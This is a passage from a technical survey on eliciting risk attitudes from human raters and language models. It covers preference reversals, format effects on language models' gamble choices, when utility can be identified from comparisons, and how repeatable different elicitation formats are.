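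The main test would use gambles that none of the models had trained on. The researchers would count how often the choice model and the price model rank a pair in opposite orders, and check whether the price model is usually the one that ranks the long shot higher. They would also use each model to train a policy, and record the average chance of winning and the average prize among the gambles the policy picks. Training a model on the mixed data would show whether pooling leads to near-indifference or to a strong preference one way. Training another that receives the question with each answer would show whether a network can reproduce the reversal on new gambles.

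If the model trained on prices favoured long shots and the one trained on choices favoured safe bets, the question format would have changed the trained system's attitude to risk. The probability equivalents would help explain why. Shubatt and Yang's account predicts that a model trained on them would favour the safe bet.

If the choice and price models agreed, the researchers should check the training answers before concluding that formats don't matter. The raters might not have reversed on these gambles, in which case the experiment didn't test the idea. If the raters did reverse but the models still agreed on new gambles, the networks must have failed to generalize the pattern, and a larger network or more data could make the reversal appear.

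## Do the risk choices of trained language models change with the question?

Training reward models on two formats would require new data from raters, but anyone can question a finished language model. Developers first train a base model to predict the text in a huge collection of writing (pretraining). They then turn it into a chatbot through post-training, which usually combines human feedback with other methods. If the feedback passes on attitudes to risk that depend on the format, post-trained models might show those attitudes.

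It isn't obvious what pattern human feedback would leave in a language model's risk choices. A language model reads the question, so it can choose one bet and put a higher price on the other, which a reward model with one score per gamble can't do. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found that models' choices don't fit any single ranking, even after controls for wording and order. But feedback collected in one format would push a model towards one ranking, so it is more likely to produce a general preference for safe bets or for long shots than a reversal between choices and prices.

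### Changing the form of a choice

Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, offered models a choice between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a sure amount between 5 and 15 tokens. They asked each of the eleven questions 50 times and estimated the sure amount at which the model switched between the gamble and the sure amount. Then they varied the form of the answer (multiple choice, free text or structured data), the order of the options, the wording, and whether they asked all eleven questions together or one at a time. The table shows how many tokens the switching point moved.

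| Model | Answer format | Option order | Together or separately | 37 rewordings, least variable 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.43 | 0.95 | 1.46 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.19 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.004 |

These numbers are spreads, and Opus 5 has the largest, so it is the least stable of the four models. The other three models' choices hardly changed. One sentence in the paper mistakenly calls Opus 5 the most stable.

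Among fifteen OpenAI models, choices mostly became more stable from one generation to the next when the question changed. The switching point of the full-size models also rose, from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.49 for GPT-5.6. A model that gambles when offered a sure 9 tokens but takes a sure 10, the gamble's expected value, would have a switching point of 9.5, because the sure amounts go up in whole tokens.

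Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that newer models are stable because they calculate the expected value, which is the same however someone asks. In support, they note that older models came closer to risk neutrality when they reasoned before answering, and when they saw all the sure amounts together. The second result could also occur if the models favoured the middle of the list, because the list runs from 5 to 15 and its middle is 10, the same as the expected value. A list centred on another number would distinguish these explanations.

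A model that calculates average payoffs can still be influenced by the question's format when the options are tied. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), GPT-5-nano took at least 99% of the gambles that were better than the sure option on average and 0.2% of those that were worse, in both the "single" and "joint" conditions. When the gamble and the sure option were equal, it gambled 14% of the time in the single condition and 44% in the joint condition. The bets in a reversal experiment are nearly tied by design, so stable choices on unequal gambles are weak evidence of stable choices there. Mikaelson and colleagues also used only even odds, so they didn't test gambles with likely or unlikely wins.

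Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found a similar weakness when two options were nearly tied. They had twelve post-trained models choose between portfolios described by expected return and standard deviation, and answer with a single letter. They estimated each model's risk attitude from 680 pairs for the open models and 400 for the others, showing every pair in both orders. All twelve were risk-averse, to different degrees, and their preferences were rarely cyclic (preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A).

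When both options were the same portfolio, however, nine of the twelve models put more than 95% of the probability on one letter, on average. Adding a third portfolio that was worse than both others also changed how strongly models preferred one of the original two. Buchanan and Foster score this with

index = 2 / (1 + e^|D|),

where D is the change in the log-odds between the original two. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.92, which corresponds to the odds changing by a factor of about 1.2. Gemma 4 averaged 0.12, or a factor of about 15. These effects seldom changed the ranking of clearly different portfolios, but for two nearly equal bets, the position of an option could decide the answer.

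Forced choices can also hide indifference. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 language models answer "equal preference" or "depends" to questions about their values. When asked for stated preferences, the models gave one of these neutral answers between 48% and 100% of the time. The questions weren't about risk, but a model indifferent between two bets could appear to reverse its preference merely because it has to pick one.

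### Stated attitudes and other kinds of task

Other studies compare a model's stated preferences with its choices. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) wrote 23 general questions, six about risk, and put each to models in ten wordings. They then described specific situations and measured how much the share of answers following a given principle changed. Across the six risk topics, the average change was 47 percentage points for GPT-4.1, which switched completely on one topic, and 26 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

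The situations differed from the general questions in content as well as form. Some varied the probabilities or the certainty of the outcomes, and a sensible person might be cautious in general but accept a particular gamble at good odds. Gu and colleagues' numbers therefore combine the effect of the question's form with reasonable responses to different risks.

People's answers to risk questionnaires don't match their behaviour well either. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) cites a large human study in which scores on different risk questionnaires agreed, but behavioural tasks correlated only weakly with the questionnaires and with each other. A similar gap in a language model is therefore not evidence of anything peculiar to its training.

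Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, tried to separate preferences from mistakes. They gave three open models 15 choice instruments from or based on behavioural economics, and 500 scenarios in each of three games about sharing and resources. For the instruments, they assumed that

P(a) = (1 − ε) × e^(kU(a)) / Σ e^(kU(b)) + ε/n,

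where U(a) is the value of option a, the sum runs over all n options, k measures how closely choices follow value, and ε is the chance of picking at random. Without k and ε, a model that merely chose erratically might seem to have unusual preferences. The version for the games also allows for short-sighted planning and repeating earlier moves.

The models' preferences differed between the two settings, and accounting for errors didn't remove the difference. Without instructions about what to value, all three models weighted their own and their partner's payoffs about equally in the instruments, but gave weight almost only to their own in the games.

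These are social and environmental preferences, not attitudes to risk. The value function doesn't penalize uncertainty, even though players in one game risk a random loss if they contribute too little. A model that contributed because it disliked the gamble could appear to care more about its partner or the environment than it does.

### The same gambles as choices and as prices

Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, come closest to the classic reversal experiment. Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a post-trained model from Google, made 3,000 choices between pairs of gambles that paid $0, $50 or $100 with varying probabilities. After each choice, a random new gamble replaced the one the model had rejected. The kinds of gambles it kept most often show its preferences. Zhu and colleagues also asked the model for the certainty equivalent of every gamble that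 had appeared.

The researchers turned each set of answers into a map of the model's preferences. The two maps looked quite different, and the one based on choices had more detail than the one based on prices. This difference doesn't establish a preference reversal, because the maps use different scales. Suppose the model values two gambles at $60 and $50, and picks the first nine times in ten. The first gamble would then be nine times as high as the second on the choice map but only 1.2 times as high on the price map, even though both maps rank it first.

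Zhu and colleagues built the maps to find ways of steering the model's behaviour, and they don't report a reversal rate. Their data should be enough to calculate one, since both gambles in each choice also have a certainty equivalent. One could count how often the model rejected the gamble with the higher certainty equivalent, and check whether that gamble usually offered a better chance of $100.

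The survey in *Artificial Finance* (2025) also has models both choose between two lotteries and state the most they would pay to play each of several lotteries. But calculating a reversal rate requires many choices between gambles that the model has also priced.

*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) uses a stricter design, though for consumer goods. It asks a model for the most a described user would pay for an item, and separately how much the price of one offer would have to change to make two offers equally good. If the user would pay up to $100 for headphones that cost $60 and up to $80 for a speaker that costs $50, the headphones are the better deal by $10, so the second answer should be that the speaker has to become $10 cheaper. As the title states, the model's answers are inconsistent. The same check would work for gambles.

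### Before and after post-training

Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, compared two base models with their post-trained "instruct" versions on a 13-question test of risk tolerance and a set of choices between random gambles. They also repeated the test with instructions to be cautious or aggressive.

| | Llama-3.1-8B, base → instruct | Qwen2.5-7B, base → instruct |
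|---|---|---|
| Risk tolerance, neutral instructions | 27.8 → 25.6 | 26.9 → 22.7 |
| Risk tolerance, cautious instructions | 21.4 → 14.7 | 17.9 → 15.9 |
| Risk tolerance, aggressive instructions | 31.2 → 42.2 | 38.2 → 44.6 |
| Gamble choices predicted by the best-fitting utility model | 69.6% → 93.9% | 74.9% → 82.7% |

The instruct versions were slightly more cautious than the base models under neutral instructions, and their choices fitted a utility model better. They also responded more strongly to instructions about risk. The base models might have fitted less well because their attitude to risk is more complicated, but the cause could equally be random answers. Reversals would be ambiguous in the same way, so a study of them should count the two directions separately.

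In *How Ethical Should AI Be?*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024) fine-tuned copies of a Mistral model on example answers that were harmless, helpful or honest. The original model invested an average of $6.98 out of $10 in an asset equally likely to double the money or lose it. A copy trained on all three kinds of example invested $1.82 and described itself as risk-averse about 98% of the time.

These two answers don't quite agree. The investment breaks even on average, so a risk-averse person who follows expected utility would invest nothing. The training used no reward model, only about 180 questions with approved answers. Ouyang and colleagues found that training on either the helpful or the honest examples alone also reduced investment, though neither kind was about risk. Post-training can therefore change a model's risk attitude even when nobody judged a gamble in the training material.

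*Instructed to Bias* (2023) found that instruction tuning (training on example instructions and answers) or RLHF introduced or strengthened several human-like biases, including the certainty effect, an extra preference for sure outcomes. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) investigated where such biases come from. They trained two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own instruction data and on the other's, with three random seeds per combination. Across 32 biases, models that shared pretraining resembled each other more than models that shared instruction data.

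| Study | Same gambles as choices and prices | Base model against post-trained version |
|---|---|---|
| Mikaelson and colleagues | No | No |
| Buchanan and Foster | No | No |
| Gu and colleagues | No | No |
| Abels and colleagues | No | No |
| Zhu and colleagues | Yes, but no reversal rate | No |
| Wang, Li and Chen | No | Yes |
| Ouyang and colleagues | No | Partly, from a model already tuned once |
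| Itzhak and colleagues | No | Yes |

None of these studies combines the two designs.

### Why a reversal wouldn't implicate the raters

If someone found that a chatbot chooses safe bets but puts higher prices on long shots, human feedback would be only one possible cause.

The pattern could come from pretraining text, which contains people's opinions about lottery tickets and investments as well as descriptions of the reversal experiments, so a model might recognize a famous pair of bets. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) tests for imitation by inventing two currencies of equal value and telling models that people prefer 11 units of one to 12 of the other. The models then choose between lotteries and safe amounts. If a model gives up money to get the popular currency, it is copying a preference unrelated to its raters' feelings about risk.

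Prompt sensitivity is another possible cause. Even if raters passed on no attitude to risk, a model could favor the option with the first label, and the prize mentioned in the question could affect the price it gives.

Later training without human labels can also change how a model treats risk. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B towards two attitudes, one almost risk-neutral and one more risk-averse, using targets calculated from a formula. The model's choices then closely matched each target.

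For the same reason, finding no reversal in a model's choices wouldn't show that the human feedback had none. If post-training on mathematics taught a model to calculate expected values, it would price both bets in the running example at about $4.46, whatever its raters had preferred.

### Isolating the feedback

Comparing a released base model with its chatbot version can't show whether feedback caused a difference in their risk choices, because developers change many things between the two. Researchers would need to start from one model that had finished pretraining and basic instruction training, then make copies that differ only in the feedback. For each copy, they could use one group of raters' answers to decide which of its recommended bets counts as better.

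| Copy | Feedback |
|---|---|
| Untouched | None |
| Choices | The bet the rater chose wins |
| Prices | The bet the same rater priced higher wins |
| Both | Both sets of winners, with the rater's question included |
| Random | Winners picked at random |

Like the reward-model experiment proposed earlier, this one would use identical pairs of bets, several random seeds and a test on new bets. The researchers would ask every copy, including the untouched one, for both choices and prices, and show the options in both orders. Repeating the experiment with a second pretrained model, as Itzhak and colleagues did, would show whether the result depends on the pretrained model used.

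If the copies trained on choices and on prices differ in risk attitude by more than copies trained with different seeds do, the difference would come from the format of the feedback. A reversal within one copy has to be compared with reversals in the untouched and random copies. Suppose the untouched and random copies each put a higher price on the long shot in 60% of the pairs where they choose the safe bet, and the copy trained on both formats does so in 80%. Feedback would then explain 20 percentage points of the reversal rate, and the other 60 would have been there before any rater judged a bet.

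## What must comparisons contain for a risk attitude to be recoverable?

A developer might be unable to learn a rater's attitude to risk even if that attitude is settled and the rater answers every question honestly and never reverses a preference. A quantity is identifiable from a kind of data if an unlimited amount of that data would determine its value. Whether a risk attitude is identifiable depends on whether raters compare outcomes or gambles, and on what the developer can safely assume about the raters' mistakes and beliefs.

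### Comparing outcomes gives only an order

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which an agent chooses between a safe action worth 0 points and a risky one that is equally likely to win some points or lose 10. If the win is worth 11 points, the risky action averages half a point and is the better choice. If the win is worth 9, it averages minus half a point, so the safe action is better.

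Raters who see only what happened, and always prefer the result with more points, will rank a win above the safe result and the safe result above a loss, whether the win is worth 9 points, 11 or a million. If the true values of the loss, the safe result and the win are −10, 0 and 11, a reward model that scores them −10, 0 and 9 still fits every answer, but a policy trained on it will refuse a gamble that it should take. Collecting more answers doesn't help, because the raters have already ranked all three possible results.

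When people say which of two outcomes they prefer, their answers determine only an ordinal utility function, which ranks the outcomes. Choosing between gambles requires a cardinal utility function, which also represents how much better one outcome is than another. Whitfill and Slocum likewise criticized comparisons of chatbot answers for providing only a ranking.

Longer clips can supply some of the missing information. If a rater prefers a clip with one win and one loss to a clip with two safe results, the win must be better than a safe result by more than the loss is worse. This works only if the value of a clip is the sum of the values of its parts, and many tasks don't offer such combinations.

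### What the mistakes reveal

Real raters sometimes pick the worse result, and under the Bradley-Terry model the frequency of these mistakes shows how far apart two results are. If ten points in the example equal one unit of score, which gives realistic error rates, the loss scores −1 and the win scores 1.1 or 0.9. The model then predicts that 73.1% of raters prefer the safe result to the loss, and that 75.0% prefer the win to the safe result if the win scores 1.1, or 71.1% if it scores 0.9. The gamble is therefore worth taking if the majority for the win over the safe result is larger than the one for the safe result over the loss. The majorities are so close that a developer would need about 4,000 answers to each question before 75.0% and 73.1% were two standard errors apart.

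*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) proves that noisy answers contain more information than perfect ones. If the developer knows the noise level, unlimited noisy comparisons of this kind determine the reward for every step that can occur. Perfect comparisons always leave the scale of the rewards open, and in some environments they allow any change to the rewards that keeps their order and leaves zero at zero.

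Skalse and colleagues also warn that many other kinds of noise wouldn't reveal the gaps. For example, raters might choose the worse outcome by mistake 10% of the time, however large the difference is. Then 90% choose the win over the safe result, 90% choose the safe result over the loss, and Bradley-Terry puts the safe result exactly halfway between the other two, whatever the win is worth. A developer could at least notice this problem, because the fitted model predicts that about 96% of raters choose the win over the loss, while the actual share is 90%.

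For a gamble at even odds, larger gaps only have to produce larger majorities, with the same relationship between gap size and majority size in both questions. The noise doesn't have to follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. At other odds, the developer also needs to know how much larger one gap is than the other, so the exact formula matters.

The weak point is the assumption that the noise is the same everywhere. That assumption failed in the earlier example of a treatment with an obvious cure and a subtle harm, and the trained policy became reckless.

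### Putting the odds in the question

If raters compare gambles, a developer doesn't have to infer from their mistakes how much more they value one outcome than another. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that people whose preferences between gambles meet a few conditions act as if they maximize expected utility. The most disputed condition, independence, requires that someone who prefers gamble A to gamble B also prefers a coin toss between A and any third gamble C to a coin toss between B and C.

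The utility function is then unique up to a positive affine transformation. We can multiply all the utilities by a positive number and add a constant, as when converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but any other change would alter some preference between gambles.

We can measure utilities in the example from Knox and colleagues by setting the loss at 0 and the win at 1, then asking how likely the win must be for the gamble to be as good as the safe result. The answer is 10/21, or 47.6%, if the win is worth 11 points, and 10/19, or 52.6%, if it is worth 9. This probability is the utility of the safe result, and if it is below 50%, the gamble is worth taking at even odds. Skalse and colleagues extend the theorem to tasks with many steps, where comparisons between gambles over whole courses of behaviour determine the total reward of each course up to the same kind of transformation.

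The shape of a person's utility function for money shows their risk attitude because dollars provide a separate scale. A cure or a side effect has no such scale. Someone who wants an 80% chance of a cure before risking harm may dislike gambling or may think the harm is very bad, and no choice between gambles can distinguish these explanations.

We can still compare people's risk attitudes. Curello, Sinander and Whitmeyer (2025) point out in *Outside options and risk attitude* that the standard definition of "less risk-averse" makes sense for outcomes of any kind. If another rater ranks the same three outcomes in the same order but would accept a 60% chance of a cure, that rater is less risk-averse about them.

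Raters can also take the odds into account without comparing gambles directly. Knox and colleagues propose that raters follow the regret rule from the driving game, which scores decisions instead of results. Such a rater prefers the risky action if the win is worth 11, even when it loses in the clip, and the safe action if the win is worth 9, even when the risky one wins. They prove that unlimited comparisons of this kind are enough to find the best policies. But the raters must know the odds and recognize a good decision even when the result is bad, and the points must already include any dislike of risk.

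Judging decisions at a single set of odds also leaves the values of individual outcomes uncertain. If a win is worth 11 and a loss −10, the gamble averages 0.5 at even odds, but it would also average 0.5 if a win were worth 1 and a loss 0. If the chance of winning later falls to 40%, the true average is −1.6, but someone using the second pair of values would calculate 0.4 and still take the gamble. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, when rewards can depend on the outcome of an action, data that depend only on the average values of actions leave those averages essentially unconstrained wherever the odds change.

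### Hard decisions reveal more than easy ones

In *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, Laidlaw and Russell (2021) consider an official who must decide which travellers to quarantine during an outbreak. If a perfect test has shown that a traveller is healthy, no official would order a quarantine, so an observer can't infer from the decision how the official weighs freedom against public health. If the traveller has some symptoms and no test result, officials with different priorities will decide differently.

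Let c be the cost of quarantining a healthy traveller and 1 − c the cost of releasing an infected one. Only the ratio of the costs affects decisions, so making them add up to 1 loses nothing. If the chance of infection is q, a quarantine has an expected cost of (1 − q)c, and a release has an expected cost of q(1 − c). The official should therefore quarantine the traveller when

q ≥ c.

An official who thinks that releasing an infected traveller is nine times as bad as a needless quarantine has a c of 0.1 and quarantines anyone with at least a 10% chance of infection. Someone who knows q for each traveller can find c by finding the value of q at which the official's decisions switch.

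How many decisions this takes depends on how many cases fall near the switching point. Let p_c be the density of cases there. To estimate c to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to observe

m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (p_c × ε)

decisions. The estimate can be off by more than ε only if no case falls within ε of c on one side, and the chance of that shrinks exponentially as decisions accumulate. If cases are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, p_c is 1, and 74 decisions are enough to find c to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. If cases near the threshold are a tenth as common, the number rises to about 740.

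Laidlaw and Russell prove that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. If every case is clear, p_c is zero, and c cannot be recovered from any number of decisions. A developer who collects only comparisons between obviously good and obviously bad risks would have the same problem.

The result also covers some imperfect decision-makers, such as an emergency doctor who looks only at blood pressure and heart rate. The same bound holds if the analyst knows which information the doctor uses. Otherwise, the analyst needs further assumptions and many more decisions, because the number needed grows in proportion to 1/ε² instead of 1/ε.

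However, the analyst must know the true probabilities, and the decision-maker must follow expected utility. An official who treats a 10% chance as if it were 20% might also start to quarantine people at 10%. That official would think a wrongful release four times as bad as a needless quarantine, but would make the same decisions as an official who takes the 10% at face value and thinks a wrongful release nine times as bad.

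### Enough variety and enough answers

Recovering a whole utility function requires varied comparisons, because even unlimited answers to one question don't reveal it. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026) gives a condition for choices between gambles with stated odds to be varied enough. With K possible outcomes, there must be at least K gambles, their probabilities must differ in enough independent ways, and shared comparisons must link the gambles. If the log-odds of a choice also equal a fixed sensitivity times the difference in expected utility, the choices determine both the sensitivity and the utilities.

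Suppose a treatment either cures or harms the patient, and the utilities are 1 for a cure, 0 for harm and v for no change. Raters first choose between a treatment with an 80% chance of a cure and one with a 50% chance. If 71% choose the better odds, their sensitivity is ln(0.71/0.29)/0.3, or about 3. They then choose between the 50% treatment and no change, and 35% choose the treatment. The log-odds are −0.62, so v is 0.5 + 0.62/3, or about 0.71. These raters want a 71% chance of a cure before they accept the treatment.

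The calculation assumes that raters are equally sensitive in both questions. But an 80% chance of a cure is plainly better than a 50% chance, so perhaps 95% of raters would choose it. The estimated sensitivity would then be 9.8, and the same 35% would imply that v is only 0.56. A system using this estimate would recommend the treatment at a 60% chance of a cure, although the raters wanted 71%.

A developer can avoid this by varying the chance of a cure until raters split evenly between treatment and no change. If noise doesn't bias answers toward either option, the chance at which they split evenly gives v, however noisy the answers are.

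When an answer doesn't state the odds, the rater's beliefs become another unknown. A rater may like a risky plan because success seems likely or because success would be very valuable, and expected utility multiplies the two. In Helzner's simulations, decision-makers with their own beliefs chose between options with three possible outcomes. Replacing 25 of their 50 choices with ones between gambles with stated odds makes the utilities identifiable in theory. Across 100 simulated datasets, this narrowed the typical uncertainty interval for the utilities by only 0.8% and didn't detectably reduce the error.

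Doubling the original choices from 25 to 50 cut the error in the sensitivity estimate by 27%. Helzner didn't choose the gambles to be especially informative about utility, so a better design could reduce the error more. But a proof that a risk attitude is identifiable doesn't guarantee that it can be recovered from a realistic dataset.

*Preference Identification* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2018) shows that even very large datasets can mislead an analyst who assumes too little. In one example, a person always prefers larger numbers and chooses between fractions strictly between 0 and 1. After any finite number of answers, some continuous preference fits them all but ranks 0 above 1.

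Requiring that more is always better removes the problem. Under such conditions, any preference that fits the answers gets closer to the true one as the data grow. Utility functions that fit the answers, however, are sure to converge only if they are selected carefully. "More is better" is a natural assumption for gambles over money, but chatbot answers rarely have an order that everyone accepts in advance.

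### When more caution looks like less

Many studies estimate a risk attitude by combining a utility curve with logistic noise. A popular curve has constant relative risk aversion, where an amount x has utility x^(1 − r)/(1 − r), or ln x when r is 1. A higher r means more aversion to risk, but in this model people with a higher r sometimes choose a safe option less often.

The table shows how often the model predicts that a person chooses $4 for sure over an even chance of $2 or $10. The last column rescales each person's utilities so that $2 and $10 are always 8 units apart, as they are when r is 0.

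| Coefficient r | Certainty equivalent of the gamble | Takes $4, usual model | Takes $4, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $6.00 | 11.9% | 11.9% |
| 1 | $4.47 | 47.2% | 36% |
| 1.6 | $3.71 | 50.8% | 60% |
| 2 | $3.33 | 51.2% | 73% |
| 3 | $2.77 | 50.8% | 90% |
| 5 | $2.38 | 50.2% | 97% |

In the usual model, a person who takes the $4 in 50.8% of choices could have a coefficient of 1.6 or 3. These are very different attitudes, since the gamble is worth $3.71 to someone with a coefficient of 1.6 and $2.77 to someone with a coefficient of 3. The predicted share peaks at about 51.3%, so the model can't fit someone who takes the $4 in 70% of choices unless the noise level changes too.

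This happens because a high r makes the utility numbers tiny. At r = 5, the safe option is much better by the person's own standards, but its utility is only 0.007 units higher, a difference much smaller than the noise. Apesteguia and Ballester show in *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models* that standard models of random choice can have this problem for choices about both risk and delay. They warn that it may bias estimates and make preferences impossible to identify.

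Rescaling restores the expected order here. Helzner describes a similar proposal by Wilcox, who argued in 2011 that analysts can compare the sensitivities of different people or problems only if they put utility on a common scale in each context. But rescaling makes its own assumption about noise, which is that people with the same r choose as consistently between $2 and $10 as between $2,000 and $10,000.

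Tung and colleagues' learners also applied the Bradley-Terry formula to values from a rule about risk. Anyone who reuses that design with human raters should check that the predicted choices always move in the right direction as the risk parameters change.

### Curved utility or distorted chances

Someone who values a 50% chance of winning $100 at $40 is risk-averse about that gamble. They may value each extra dollar equally but treat the 50% chance as if it were 40%. Or they may treat the probability correctly but value each extra dollar less than the last. If their utility is x^α, the second explanation requires 40^α = 0.5 × 100^α, which gives an α of about 0.756. A single price can't distinguish these explanations, however often the person repeats it.

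A second gamble can help tell the two explanations apart. If the worse result is $50 instead of nothing, the first explanation gives a value of $70 (50 + 0.40 × 50), and the second gives about $74.

| Gamble | Linear utility, 50% treated as 40% | Power utility (α = 0.756), correct probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Even chance of $100 or nothing | $40 | $40 |
| Even chance of $100 or $50 | $70 | About $74 |
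| 10% chance of $100, otherwise nothing | Depends on how the person treats 10% | About $5 |

In the last row, the curved utility function makes the person cautious about the long shot as well, but a person who distorts probabilities might treat the 10% chance as 15%, value the long shot at $15 and look risk-seeking. A system that learned the wrong explanation from even-chance gambles could therefore give bad advice about rare outcomes.

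Four dollars is a small difference to rely on. If a person's prices vary as much as those of the student Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed, that variation could easily hide it. Mixtures of the two explanations also fit the $40 price. Under one such mixture, with an α of 0.85 and a 50% chance treated as about 46%, the second gamble is worth about $72.

Even a clear answer of $70 wouldn't show what causes the distortion. Shubatt and Yang's experiments suggest that part of it may come from how the question is asked, and adding more gambles in the same format wouldn't reveal that.

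### Different crowds, same percentages

Developers usually combine answers from many raters. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer proved in 2006 that if every rater follows expected utility, we can work out exactly how common each risk attitude is from the percentages choosing each gamble in every possible set of gambles. *Random Non-Expected Utility* (Lin, 2020) shows that these percentages are not always enough when raters follow other rules.

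For example, two pairs of gambles might have prizes of $0, $50 and $100. In each pair, the steady gamble usually pays $50, and the bold one pays either $100 or nothing.

| | Steady gamble | Bold gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Good odds | 30% chance of $100, 65% of $50, 5% of nothing | 60% chance of $100, 40% of nothing |
| Poor odds | 5% chance of $100, 65% of $50, 30% of nothing | 40% chance of $100, 60% of nothing |

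Under the utility functions in one of Lin's examples, half of one population would choose the steady gamble when the odds are good and the bold one when they are poor, and the other half would do the opposite. In a second population, half would choose the steady gamble both times and half the bold one both times. Each gamble gets 50% of the choices in both populations at either odds, although only the second population has people who are consistently cautious or consistently bold. Lin proves that the two populations would produce the same percentages for every possible set of gambles over these prizes.

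To tell them apart, the developer must know which answers came from the same person, so the dataset must keep the raters' identities. Lin shows that, for one class of preferences over three prizes, each person's answers to three two-way choices are enough to recover the mix.

Lin also gives an example in which the percentages fit expected utility perfectly even though no individual follows it. A good fit to pooled data is therefore weak evidence about any particular rater.

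### Fallbacks the developer can't see

Raters may also assume something that the question doesn't mention. A programmer judging risky code changes, for example, might assume that anyone can restore the old version if the new one fails. This assumption makes a risky change look better, because a failure would do little harm.

In the model of Curello and colleagues, the decision-maker sees the result of a gamble and then takes the fallback if it is better. The effective value of a result is therefore the average of

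max(v, k),

where v is the value of the result and k is the value of the fallback, which may be uncertain. Take someone whose utility is the square root of money, choosing between a sure $40 and an even chance of $100 or nothing. Without a fallback, the sure amount has a utility of 6.3 and the gamble only 5, so the person takes the $40. If a friend has promised that the person will end up with at least $30, the gamble's utility rises to 7.7 and the person takes it instead.

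Curello and colleagues prove that an available fallback always makes people look less risk-averse than they are. They also prove that, under mild conditions, a hidden fallback could explain any reduction in risk aversion. Choices therefore give a lower limit on a person's true risk aversion but no upper limit, and we can infer almost nothing from them about the fallback. In one of their examples, the measured coefficient of risk aversion is the true coefficient minus a number that describes how good the fallback is. A measured coefficient of 0.01 could mean a true coefficient of 0.01 with no fallback, or 0.03 with a good fallback.

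A model trained on the programmer's judgements would be too bold in a setting where nobody can undo a mistake. A developer can reduce this risk by stating in the question what happens after a bad result. Curello and colleagues' results imply that if all raters have the same fallback in mind, the developer can correctly rank them from least to most risk-averse, even without knowing how risk-averse any of them would be with no fallback.

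## Which ways of asking about risk give the most stable answers?

Comparisons that could reveal a risk attitude in theory are of little use if raters would answer them differently next week. Economists and psychologists have compared dozens of ways of asking about risk. No format does best on every count, partly because "stable" can mean at least four things:

- People give the same answer when asked again a few minutes later.
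- They give the same answer months later.
- Their answer agrees with what they say in other formats.
- Their answer predicts what they do when they face a risk.

A format can do well on one of these and badly on another. A rater who always picks the option on the left gives the same answer every time, but those answers predict nothing. Someone who becomes more careful after having a child may answer differently a year later, and both answers can be accurate.

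Researchers usually measure stability with a correlation between two sets of answers. The correlation is 1 if raters keep exactly the same positions relative to each other, and near 0 if the first answers don't help predict the second. It would still be 1 if all raters became more cautious by the same amount, so it doesn't detect shifts that affect everyone equally.

### The main formats

Hackethal, Kirchler and colleagues (2020) used four standard tasks in *On the (Ir)Relevance of Monetary Incentives in Risk Preference Elicitation Experiments*. Several of the examples below come from those tasks.

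| Format | Example | What the answer gives |
|---|---|---|
| Single choice | The safe bet or the long shot | The preferred option |
| Certainty equivalent | The sure sum that is as good as an even chance of €45 or nothing | A value in money |
| Probability equivalent | The chance of winning $24 that is as good as the safe bet | A value as a probability |
| List of paired gambles | Ten choices between a gamble paying €24 or €19.20 and one paying €46.40 or €1.20, as the chance of the higher prize rises | The row where the person switches to the bolder gamble |
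| Ordered set | One pick from six even-chance options, from a certain €21 to a gamble on €52 or €2 | A rank from cautious to bold |
| Investment task | How much of €24 to put into a project that returns 2.5 times the stake or nothing | An amount |
| Self-report | How willing the person is to take risks, from 0 to 10 | A rating |

A price list and a staircase can each produce either kind of equivalent. A staircase is a short series of choices in which the sure amount rises each time the person takes the gamble and falls each time they refuse it.

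Economists normally pay participants according to their choices, whereas raters seldom gain or lose anything from the outcomes they judge. This difference may have little effect on their answers. Hackethal and colleagues gave the staircase and the last three money tasks in the table to 1,727 students, bank clients and professional investors, and paid some of them a fixed fee regardless of their choices. In 10 of 12 comparisons, paying by results made no systematic difference. In the other two, students and professionals were slightly more cautious on the list of paired gambles when real money depended on it. The stakes were modest, so the result may not hold for large sums.

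### Asking again the same day

Csermely and Rabas (2017), in *How to reveal people's preferences*, tested nine versions of the price list on 96 people in Vienna. The lists differed in what changed from row to row, such as the sure amount, a prize or a probability. They were designed so that switching at a given row implied the same risk attitude on every list, assuming expected utility and constant relative risk aversion. After finishing all nine, each participant saw three of them again, at most about half an hour later, without being told they were repeats.

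| What changes from row to row | Rank correlation between first and second answers | Average move, in rows |
|---|---|---|
| The sure amount (a certainty equivalent) | 0.51 | 1.37 |
| The chance of winning, against a fixed sure amount (in effect a probability equivalent) | 0.51 | 1.60 |
| The chances in a pair of gambles | 0.23 | 1.33 |
| The higher prize in a pair of gambles | 0.45 | 1.24 |
| Both prizes and chances in a pair of gambles | 0.19 | 1.85 |

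Each list had nine possible answers, so someone who answered at random both times would give answers about three rows apart on average. People were more consistent than that, but their answers often shifted by a row or two. They rated the last list in the table the hardest of the nine lists, and their answers to it were among the least repeatable.

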